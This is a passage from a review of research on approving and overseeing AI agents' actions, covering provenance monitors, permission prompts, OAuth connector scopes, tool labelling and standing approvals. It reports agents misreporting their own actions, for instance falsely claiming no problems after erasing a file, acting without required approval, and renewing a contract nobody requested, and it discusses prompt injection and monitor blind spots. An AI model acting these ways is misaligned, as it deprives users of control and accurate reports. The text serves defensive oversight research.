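The monitor records the calls the agent actually issues, with their arguments and effects. When the agent writes a file, the monitor lists every input as an ancestor of the file, even if the agent might have used only part of it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares this record with the user's restriction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. The unknown verdict prevents an action from being treated as safe when evidence is missing. In the invoice example, genuine totals also descend from the raw rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent derived the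 file as well as its ancestry.

In 120 test cases with a violation, the monitor raised an alert in 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" in six and missed seven. In 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier events, it caught only 20% of the cumulative violations. Without the comparison with the user's own restriction, it caught 37.5%, and false alerts tripled. So general warnings about sensitive actions work much less well than warnings based on what the user asked for.

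The researchers also let the monitor block actions directly. Two agents running small language models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the block, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the block, each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of cumulative violations instead of 86%. It also blocked whatever it could not assess, so the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Real tools from different suppliers often won't report everything they do, so a product may perform closer to the lower figures.

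Letting the agent describe its own action would be an easier way to produce a readable prompt, but the description could mislead the person approving the action, either through an honest error or because hidden instructions have influenced the agent. The reports of file damage give some idea of how often agents misunderstand their own actions. In the cases where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could establish the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. The percentages cover completed actions in reports that people filed because something had gone wrong, so they do not apply to ordinary requests. Still, if an agent does not know what it has just done, its description of its next action is unreliable.

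The recorded arguments don't have this problem, provided that the action shown is the one that runs. But they can be accurate and still uninformative, as `python3 setup.py` was, so the ledger adds recorded effects and history. An agent's summary can accompany the record to explain why the agent proposed the action, but it should not be the only thing the user sees.

The absence of a prompt can also mislead users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting for each permission, but it once created an email draft without asking while that setting was on. The technical record of the call was tagged as not requiring approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft does little harm, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" may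 reasonably assume that the agent has not acted if no prompt appears. Michael and Roesner describe this as giving users the appearance of more control than they have.

### Displays that speed up checking but raise false confidence

A clearer display can make people more certain without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants mostly judged finished answers rather than pending actions, but they faced the similar problem of finding the one step that mattered in a long record.

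In the first study, participants supervised the agent through an existing interface that listed its steps, with summaries and screenshots. They missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. One participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

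The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. The same reasoning could lead someone to approve the invoice email, because the plan called for sending a report to the auditor.

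In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and compared this interface with the original. Participants who correctly found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy was similar, at 77% and 73% respectively. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The study was small, and neither effect is firmly established: the interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence reaches down to about zero.

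The new interface marked each satisfied requirement with a green tick. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand to match the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. These results could both hold if accurate summaries improve people's judgement and inaccurate ones make them surer of their mistakes. A ledger built on a monitor that misses 14% of cumulative violations would sometimes be wrong or omit violations, and nobody has yet measured whether people would notice. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately false or incomplete summaries.

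Until someone tests this, the safest design is one that shows users the limits of the evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers stayed confident while missing errors, and concluded that users need help noticing when their checks are too weak to justify a verdict. An approval prompt could simply include a line stating that the harness has not examined what a script does.

### What practitioners weigh

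People who use agents at work already look for information that most prompts leave out. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they skim them. Some focus on one detail, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% concentrating on the command or title.

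Their decisions depend on the type of action, how far it can reach and whether it fits the task. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and about four in five were more willing when the access had clear limits or the agent worked in an isolated environment. But 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing to allow an action that did not fit the task. Majorities would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrative control of the computer (56.1%).

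A prompt that shows only the command usually lets a programmer see whether the action reads, writes or deletes. It is much less useful for judging whether the action fits the task, particularly if the agent has been working for an hour. Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did too much. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace for a change to a single project, and the agent changed other projects as well. Restating the original request next to the action, as the ledger does, addresses this problem directly.

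Practitioners also care whether they can undo an action. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings where they can't. The file reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* support treating reversibility separately from the type of action. Among cases where the outcome was known, 31% of the damage was easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% was at least partly permanent. The harness would have to check that an action is reversible before telling the user so, because version control covers only the files it tracks and often leaves out sensitive ones. Read-only access also isn't always as safe as practitioners assume, because once an agent has read a password, that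 exposure can't be undone.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they thought they had set. Users often want the agent to look for another route, for example if it can finish the task without a sensitive file, but not if they objected to the aim itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives the example of a password file. A user may mean that the agent must not read that file, or that it must not attempt anything that requires the password, and a single "deny" button does not distinguish between the two. Some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion.

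These findings are based on what practitioners say they do. The volunteers came from professional contacts and online communities and may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users. They are also software professionals, so people who use an agent mainly for email and shopping may weigh things differently. But people need no technical knowledge to care whether an action fits the task and whether a mistake can be undone, so both are good candidates to include in any prompt.

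### A vague prompt, rewritten

For the invoice example, a typical prompt might look like this:

> The agent wants to use Mail to send report.csv.
>
> Allow / Deny / Always allow

A more specific version would be:

> You asked the agent to send the external auditor "summary totals only".
>
> Action: email report.csv to the external auditor.
>
> Contents: the agent copied raw invoice rows into this file. (View the steps)
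>
> Effect: the auditor will receive the raw rows.
>
> Undo: not possible after sending.
>
> Send / Don't send this file / Don't send raw invoice rows to anyone during this task

The wording about the contents departs slightly from the sample statement by Hossain and colleagues. It uses "copied" instead of "built from" so that the user can see what is wrong. A file of genuine totals would also be "built from" raw rows, so a user who saw that phrase might refuse a good summary. The harness would fill in the action, the contents and the effect from its own records, and would write "unknown" for any it could not establish.

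The rewritten prompt has no "always allow" button, because the next file called `report.csv` might have different contents. It offers two ways to refuse, one for the file and one for the aim. Refusing the aim is useful only if the harness enforces the refusal by checking later calls against it. If the harness only passes the user's sentence to the model, the refusal is another instruction of the kind that failed to protect Summer Yue's inbox.

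## Do users understand what a connector can reach?

An approval prompt covers one action, but the user has already made a much broader decision by connecting an account. Connecting a mailbox, which may take only a few clicks, determines which messages an agent can read and what it can do with them. When researchers show people a consent screen and ask what it grants, nearly all recognise that the access is broad, but this doesn't mean they can predict what an agent will do with it.

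### One connection, five decisions

Suppose a user connects a work mailbox so that an agent can send invoices. "Connect this account" runs together five decisions:

| Decision | Example for a mail connector | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which server to trust | The mail provider's own server | The user's or an administrator's choice of connector |
| Whose identity to use | The user's work address | The account the user signs in to |
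| Which data the agent can read | All mail in that account | The OAuth scope and the connector's tools |
| Which actions it can take | Search, draft and send, but not delete | The OAuth scope and the connector's tools |
| Which actions need a new approval | Sending | The harness's settings |

Trust in the connector's server matters because it sits between the agent and the mailbox. If an outside company runs the server, that company's software may hold the credential that opens the mailbox. Users have many servers to choose from, with more than 950 listed in Anthropic's directory, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. In some organisations, an administrator can authorise a connector once for all employees, who inherit the access through their existing work accounts. An employee could therefore start using a connected agent without having agreed to the connection.

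A familiar name doesn't reliably identify a server. Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two connectors can both offer a tool called `search`. Under the protocol, harnesses also shouldn't rely on the names servers give themselves to tell them apart, because two servers can use the same name. A user with two mail connectors might not know which one the prompt "Mail wants to search" refers to.

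Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, notes that Claude Code connects to outside services under the user's identity. If it sends an email, the recipient may have no sign that an agent was involved. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, OpenAI recommends giving agents identities distinct from those of employees, so that an organisation can see whether an agent or an employee acted. Soldani also warns that a scheduled routine in Claude Code runs with every connected credential. A user who connects a mailbox to send one invoice may also give an unrelated overnight job access to it.

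### How scopes and tool lists limit the agent

In a typical OAuth connection, the user signs in on the mail service's own page and approves a scope. The service then issues an access token, a credential that the connector presents with each request. The mail service checks the token each time and rejects any request outside the approved scope.

The tool list also limits what an agent can do through a connector. If a server's token permits sending mail but the server offers only `search_mail` and `read_message`, the agent cannot send mail through that connector. MCP lets a server match the list to the permissions the user granted, so that an agent with read-only access is not offered a send tool.

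The scope is the stronger limit because it restricts both the server and the agent, while the tool list restricts only the agent. If an attacker takes over the server and its token permits sending mail, the attacker can send mail even if the list has no tool for it. A short tool list therefore reduces what the agent can do, but a narrow scope is still needed to limit what a compromised server can do.

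Narrow scopes are often unavailable. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged that 50 of them (81%) requested more access than they needed. For instance, Uber's travel feature looks for flight confirmations but has to request access to all of a user's email, because Gmail has no narrower scope that would work. The researchers inferred what each app needed from its description, so some judgements could be wrong, but a closer inspection of 11 apps supported them. The study covered ordinary apps, but an AI connector to a Google account has to choose from the same scopes.

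A general-purpose harness also has little basis for choosing a narrow scope, since the user's future requests are unknown. Under the authorisation rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can specify which scopes to request when it first refuses a request for lack of authorisation, and the harness then requests those. If the server specifies none, the harness requests all the scopes the server advertises. The user and the mail service can then decide what to grant, so limiting access depends largely on the consent screen.

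Asking for fewer permissions at the start would ease that burden. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists incremental scope consent among the additions in the November 2025 revision. A mail connector can begin with permission to read and request permission to send when a task first requires it. The user then has a concrete reason for the request, such as an invoice to send. But the user also wants to finish the task at that point, which may make a careless approval more likely.

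### Consent, and a tool's description of itself

One of Model Context Protocol's key principles is that "users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Software can check for consent by looking for a valid token, but it can't check whether the user understood, and the token is no evidence that they did. The specification also recommends that harnesses make clear which tools the model can use, but this wouldn't show whether the user understood those tools.

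The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports MCP, points out that OAuth records consent only once, when the user grants access, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined. The foundation makes the agent's own software responsible for checking whether the user still wants the action. In practice, approval prompts therefore have to cover whatever the original consent did not.

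A harness can decide when to prompt by using a tool's annotations, which are labels the server supplies about the tool's behaviour. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, list four things annotations can indicate: whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. They suggest that a harness might approve a read-only tool automatically and ask before running a destructive one.

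A dishonest developer can label a tool that deletes mail as read-only, so harnesses may rely on annotations only from trusted servers. A user who trusts a server with their mail may also, without realising it, be relying on its annotations to determine which of its tools trigger approval prompts. Honest developers can mislabel tools too, so even a trusted server's annotations may be wrong.

### What a consent screen leaves out

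*Let the Agent Do It?* found in its survey that people readily accept read-only access. Read-only access protects a mailbox from deletion, but it doesn't keep the contents private once the agent has another way to send them out. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before the agent sends a reply doesn't stop it from disclosing the records by another permitted route.

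Data that an agent reads through one connector may leave through another. A user might give the agent read-only access to mail and, a month later, permission to create and share documents. Neither consent screen mentions the other service. Together, the two grants let the agent copy a bank statement from the mailbox into a document that anyone with the link can open. The mail service still enforces its scope correctly, because the agent never uses it to send anything.

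The number of routes data can take between services grows much faster than the number of consent screens. Someone with ten connectors, each able to read and write, has approved ten connections, but data could pass from one service to another in 90 ways. OpenAI advises organisations to test capabilities in combination as well as individually. This is reasonable for a security team with an approved list of connectors, but an individual adding them one at a time can hardly be expected to do it.

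The harness is better placed to detect a dangerous combination because it can check all the connectors at once. Hungerford and colleagues discuss a proposal to label tools by whether they read private data, expose the agent to untrusted content, or can send data out. If untrusted content might have influenced a session, the harness would prevent the session from combining all three, or require a person's approval. Several proposals to extend MCP would define such labels. But the rule would be hard to apply. A mailbox, for example, holds private messages, receives text from strangers and can send mail anywhere, so a single connector with read and send access has all three properties. Strictly applied, the rule would require approval for nearly every email the agent sent after reading the inbox.

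Connectors can also change after the user has approved them. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and advises keeping new actions blocked until someone has reviewed them. MCP also permits tool lists to change. A server that supports change notifications should notify any harness that has subscribed to them, and the harness can then fetch the new list. The rules for these notifications don't cover whether the harness has to tell the user about the change.

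The effect of an update depends largely on the scope the user originally granted. If the user granted only the right to read mail, the mail service will reject a newly added `send_email` tool until the user grants more. If the original scope already covered sending, the new tool can work immediately, with no second consent screen. Requesting excess access at the start therefore exposes extra data and also removes a check that would have stopped a later update from expanding what the agent can do.

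A harness could save the tool list the user approved and compare it with each new version. It would keep new tools, and old tools whose inputs had changed, turned off until the user had seen them, since a new "forward to" field can matter as much as a new tool. This check wouldn't catch a server that changed what a tool does but left its name, description and inputs the same.

### Show the effect, the resource and the destination

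For consequential actions, OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, "not merely the name of a familiar service". For the mail connector, "Allow the agent to use Mail?" gives only the service, while "Send the March invoice from your work account to Dana's address" gives all three details. People may trust a mail service they have used for years and still not know where this particular message is going.

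OpenAI directs this advice at consequential actions, but it would also improve the connection screen. The screen could show that the connector can read every message in the work account and send mail from it to any address. It could also show what the new connector makes possible in combination with the old ones, for example that the agent will be able to copy mail into shared documents. The harness would have to supply that information, because the mail provider doesn't know which other services the user has connected.

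Knowing an action's effect, resource and destination still doesn't establish that the user wanted it. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent's work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A reviewer would also need to see the original task.

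The guide offers this advice without testing it on users, though the results of the experiment by Hossain and colleagues point the same way.

### What users of five agents could control

Michael and Roesner examined how commercial agents handle these decisions in practice. They connected the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots to a Gmail account created for the study and asked them to draft and send email. They gave two desktop agents, Claude Cowork and Codex, access to a local folder. The fifth product, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked through a remote browser. Where a product had permission settings, the researchers repeated the tasks under each one in a new session, then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it. The results describe the products between late May and July 2026:

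| Agent | What users could set in advance | What it asked during the work | Where users lacked control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Approval for actions set to "Needs approval", with exceptions | Claude approved some of these actions itself, and users could not turn this off |
| Claude Cowork | Which folder it could use | Permission for actions such as deleting files | Users could not withdraw a permission from a session that already had it |
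| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval of actions in advance | Approval for every action covered by a permission | Users could not reduce the prompts |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | No permission requests | Users could not set limits on the remote browser |
| Codex | Whether a person or an automated reviewer decides | Approval from the user, by default | The reviewer applied to all tools in a session or none |

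Users may learn little from a connector's settings about what an agent can reach overall. In ChatGPT's chat mode, the user had to approve each Gmail action, but in agent mode, ChatGPT could open Gmail in its remote browser without that approval. A user who had limited the connector might reasonably have believed that the limits covered all of ChatGPT's access to the mailbox, when they covered only access through the connector.

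When Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, it showed a misleading warning that suggested the permission would end when the user began a new task. New sessions did start without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner found no way to remove the permission permanently from within the app. Users had to use the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall Cowork.

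The Claude chatbot created email drafts without asking, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. To prevent it, users had to block the tool altogether, because the only other setting was "Always allow". By contrast, when the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text resembled a prompt injection, it refused, citing OpenAI's automatic safety checks.

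The walkthrough shows which controls two companies offered, but not how well ordinary users understood them. The researchers could see the interfaces and some of Claude's tool calls, but not the products' internal rules, and agents may behave differently from one run to the next. Vendors also change these settings often. The findings about misleading controls still matter for comprehension, because even an attentive user will be misled if the product doesn't follow the setting on the screen.

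Withdrawing access can be as confusing as granting it. According to Li, Tian and Jin, most OAuth providers let an app keep its access until it has gone unused for six months, and a few never end it. OpenAI distinguishes between stopping an agent and revoking its authority. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A user who clicks "Disconnect" during a task may therefore have only stopped the agent or only revoked its authority.

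### Recognising broad access and predicting its use

The best evidence that people understand consent screens comes from a survey by Li, Tian and Jin. They recruited 100 people in the United States and described three apps that connect to Google accounts: Zoom to a calendar, Uber to email and Notability to stored files. For each app, participants saw either the conventional consent screen or a narrower one made possible by OAuthHub, a system the researchers built to filter data on the user's device. They then chose from four descriptions of the data the app could access.

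With the conventional screen, 97% recognised that Zoom would have access to all their calendar events, 94% that Uber would have access to all their email, and 91% that Notability would have access to all their files. They also seemed to care how broad the access was, since more than 40% said they were unlikely to grant each request. For Zoom, the share unlikely to grant access fell from 42.5% with the conventional screen to 12.0% with the narrower one. One participant wrote, "I don't think Uber needs access to all of my emails". These participants could tell broad access from narrow access and preferred the narrow kind, so they were able to understand at least some permissions.

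However, the survey gave participants a reason to read the screen, because they answered a question about it immediately after seeing it. For Uber, the correct answer was "All of your emails". Outside a survey, many people would not read the screen at all, as Felt and colleagues found with Android permissions. The share who understand a consent screen is therefore probably much lower than 91% to 97% when people click through it on the way to something else.

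The question also covered only what each app could access, not what it could do. Zoom's request included permission to edit and permanently delete calendars, and Notability's included permission to delete any file in the user's Google Drive. Participants could answer perfectly without noticing these permissions. At least one noticed and worried that Zoom might make mistakes while editing the calendar. The survey doesn't show how many others would have recognised the risk if asked.

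The larger problem in applying the result to AI agents is that these apps have a fixed purpose. Uber's app has broad access, but its developers decided in advance to look for travel bookings, so a user who knows what the app is for can roughly guess what it will do with the mailbox. The timing is predictable too. Of the 62 apps, 36 needed data when the user did something, 19 at scheduled times and seven only during installation. With an agent, the model determines what to read and when, based on the task and what it has read so far. The user can therefore predict much less from the consent screen, even if its wording is identical.

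Someone who has connected both mail and a document service might ask an agent to find the March invoice. To predict what could happen, they would have to know whether the agent might open their bank statements while searching, whether it could copy a message into a shared document without asking, and whether a stranger's email could change what it does. Knowing that the agent can read "all of your emails" helps with only the first question. The other two depend on the second connector, the harness's settings and how the model responds to hidden instructions.

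A direct test would ask people to make predictions like these and compare their answers with what the agent could do. Neither the OAuthHub survey nor the walkthrough by Michael and Roesner did this. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that plain descriptions of access work when people read them. It gives no reason to assume that someone who has read one will foresee how an agent might use that access.

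### Labelling tools by their consequences

If people struggle to infer consequences from scopes and tool names, software could do it for them. Yan tested this with 538 tools from 36 MCP servers. Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones, using each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. They recorded what each tool could do, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending money, as well as whether it handled sensitive data and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. They agreed closely, so their labels are a reasonable standard for comparison.

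Yan then compared four automatic methods of identifying a tool's actions. Exact agreement means a method produced the full set of action labels that people had chosen. Main-action agreement allows missing or extra secondary labels.

| Method | Exact agreement | Main-action agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the tool's description and inputs | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | 43.3% | 78.3% |
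| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The OAuth-style method assigned each tool to a broad level (read, write or admin) and then gave it every action label for that level. It usually included the main action but seldom produced the right set of labels. One would expect this if a broad "write" level groups actions that matter very differently to a user, such as saving a draft and deleting a message. Yan constructed the three levels for the comparison, so the 16.7% does not measure any real provider's scopes. A mail service with separate scopes for reading and sending would do better.

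The language model's 72.5% exact agreement is slightly high because it includes 20 tools that Yan used to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, exact agreement was 69.0%, while main-action agreement remained 90.0%. The model's labels matched people's on sensitive data for 77.8% of these tools, and on effects on the outside world for 86.9%. The selection of difficult tools probably lowered these figures relative to a typical set. The collection also contained more developer and database tools than most consumers would connect, so the results for mail and shopping could differ.

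Letting through an action the user has forbidden is much more dangerous than blocking one the user allows. Yan simulated a user who had forbidden a category of action, such as deleting. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the other tools. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools let through only to 11%, and increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so the user never saw most of the dangerous errors.

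The labels for some difficult tools were also unstable. Yan had the model label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools received the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones received different action labels on different runs. If a harness relabelled such a tool after an update, the tool could start running without a prompt even though it had not changed. Yan's software saves the labels, which avoids these random changes but can also preserve a wrong label. Yan kept these errors out of an accompanying user study of permission rules by using fixed labels checked in advance.

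Even if the people and the model had agreed on every label, the labels could still be wrong about what a tool does, because both judged tools by their descriptions and nobody ran the tools. Yan also didn't test descriptions written to deceive the model, which a malicious server would have reason to supply. And because the labels apply to a tool in general, an email to Dana and an email to a stranger get the same one. Labels could help a connection screen explain that a connector can send mail or delete files, but an approval prompt still has to show the particular recipient and attachment.

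Yan concludes that the labelling system is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. It is safer when combined with a narrow OAuth scope. If the model mistakes a tool that deletes mail for one that reads it, the harness may allow the call without asking the user, but the mail service will still reject the call if the scope grants only read access.

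## How much does one approval cover?

One approval can cover a single tool call or thousands. In Claude Code's prompt for `npm test`, "Yes" covers one run, while "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" covers every later command of that form in the project. Broader approvals interrupt users less often, and people may think harder about one big decision than about fifty small ones. But they also allow actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet.

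### Five sizes of approval

| Unit | What the user approves | What it saves | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | One tool with one set of arguments | Nothing, because the next call needs its own prompt | Effects that the arguments do not reveal |
| Batch | Several listed calls with one answer | Every prompt after the first | What to do if only some of the calls are acceptable |
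| Plan | A description of the work | Effort spent on the wrong approach, and often later prompts | The exact calls, which the agent chooses later |
| Session | A class of actions until the session ends | Further prompts for that class | Whether each action fits the task |
| Standing permission | Every matching call, including in later sessions | Prompts for weeks or months | Whether the user would still agree when the task is different |

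In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends partly on the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in the same repository. An equivalent approval for editing files ends with the session. A user who gives both approvals in one session may not realise that only the one for the shell command will carry over to the next.

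Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. This is a sensible safeguard, but the prompt often shows a pattern, and the user has to work out what it covers. An asterisk in a pattern stands for any text. `git log *` allows only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` allows every command in Git, the version-control program, including those that discard work or publish it. Anthropic also warns about programs used to run other programs. For example, a rule allowing `devbox run *` would permit `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

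When a user approves a plan in Claude Code's plan mode, they approve a permission mode for the session, not a list of permitted calls. Two people who approve identical plans can therefore end up with very different protection. The agent first explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user agrees. The user then chooses how it should proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, one answer keeps a prompt for each edit, and another passes later actions to the automated reviewer. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, that second answer instead turns off nearly all further prompts.

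A session's permissions can also outlast the work, as Michael and Roesner found when they reopened old sessions in Claude Cowork.

### Five actions behind one button

Suppose a user asks an agent to get the March invoice to Dana, and the agent proposes five actions with a single "Approve" button:

1. Save the invoice in the Finance folder.
2. Let anyone with the link open the Finance folder.
3. Email Dana the link.
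4. Mark the invoice as sent in the accounts spreadsheet.
5. Add the payment date to the calendar.

The user should refuse the second action, because the folder also contains bank statements and Dana needs only one file. The other four actions are fine. With five separate prompts, a careful user could refuse the second action and approve the rest, for an unsafe approval rate of 0% and a legitimate approval rate of 100%. With one button, even a user who reads every line and understands the problem can only approve all five actions, which makes both rates 100%, or refuse all five, which makes both rates 0%.

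A checkbox beside each action would help, but the actions depend on one another. If the user unticks the second one, the third sends Dana a link she can't open. The harness would have to detect this and return the remaining actions to the agent, which might then propose attaching the invoice to the email, a new call that the user hasn't approved.

The agent also needs every argument in a batch before it prompts the user. If it has to open the invoice to find the payment date, the prompt can show only that the agent will add whatever date it finds. Batching is therefore safest for independent actions with known arguments and effects the user can undo, such as renaming twenty files. An action that shares data or sends a message is better in its own prompt.

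In Claude Code, a common form of batch is the chained shell command, which joins several commands on one line with symbols such as `&&`. Answering "Yes" runs the whole line. The harness checks each command against its rules separately, so permission for one doesn't extend to another that follows it. But if the user chooses "don't ask again", Anthropic says the harness saves a separate standing rule for each command that needed approval, up to five.

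### Why people refuse more plans than single requests

The best argument for larger units comes from Anthropic's August article, which reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan comes at a natural pause, before the agent has changed anything, and describes the work in ordinary language. A user who can't tell what `python3 setup.py` will do may still have a firm opinion about whether to replace the project's database.

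But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. In Claude Code, they do so by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling the agent what to change. Someone who wants a different design, or thinks the agent has misunderstood the request, gives the same answer as someone who has spotted a dangerous step. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm, and some of the 39% probably came from people who were just revising a draft.

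A plan also gives users more to object to than a single step does. Suppose users object to 3% of individual steps and reject any plan containing such a step. If the objections are independent, users will reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). The steps in a real plan are not independent permission requests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the gap in rejection rates could appear even if users read plans no more closely than single steps.

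Researchers could help settle the question by planting a harmful step in some plans and counting how many people object to it. Anthropic's controlled study planted its dangerous commands only in single prompts.

Even a carefully read plan leaves later decisions to the agent. The user may want to "remove the unused files," but the agent can still cause harm by choosing the wrong ones. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Approving a plan can replace many prompts about the direction of the work, but not a check on a deletion whose target the agent hasn't yet chosen.

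### Stopping partway through a task

Users can also check an agent's work at intervals, rather than after every step or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to place those checks. They first watched eight people use three agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

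When the result was wrong, participants usually searched the agent's history from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the remaining work. If nobody noticed an early mistake until the end, the agent therefore had to redo much of the task. Mistakes are also more likely in longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

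Zhou and colleagues turned this into a scheduling problem. For each possible stretch of work between two checks, they calculated:

Expected time = time to check + (chance of no mistake × time for the rest of the task) + the sum, over each step where the first mistake might occur, of (chance of a first mistake there × time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task)

The algorithm picks the checkpoints with the lowest total. More frequent checks take more of the user's time but limit how much work a mistake can spoil, so less reliable agents and slower tasks need more frequent checks.

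In one study, 48 participants tried a schedule of intermediate checks with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with checks during the work and once with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the checks during the task, seven preferred one at the end, and two had no preference. The intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Each check was also 38% quicker, since it covered fewer steps.

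Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. An early check is especially valuable because it can reveal a misunderstanding of the task before the agent builds on it.

These results support using medium-sized units to catch ordinary mistakes, but they provide little evidence about security. Six of the seven trials each participant completed contained a mistake, so looking for one was nearly always worthwhile. The user experiment had no condition with a prompt before every action, so the 39 participants were choosing between some checks and a single final one. The schedule also counts only the time lost to a mistake, not lost money or leaked data. Participants checked steps that the agent had already taken, which works for a shopping cart but not for an email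 that has already been sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems, but these checks would have to happen before the agent acts.

### How many people give standing permission

Many Claude Code users have given permissions broad enough to make later prompts nearly irrelevant. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created at least one rule allowing shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent. A rule for `python *` lets the agent run any Python program, which can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

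It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover all active users, 48% had a rule that let the agent run almost anything, which would be nearly everyone who had written a rule. If they cover only users with rules, the figure is about 24% of active users, which would still mean that roughly one in four had effectively opted out of approving shell commands one at a time. Anthropic also says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

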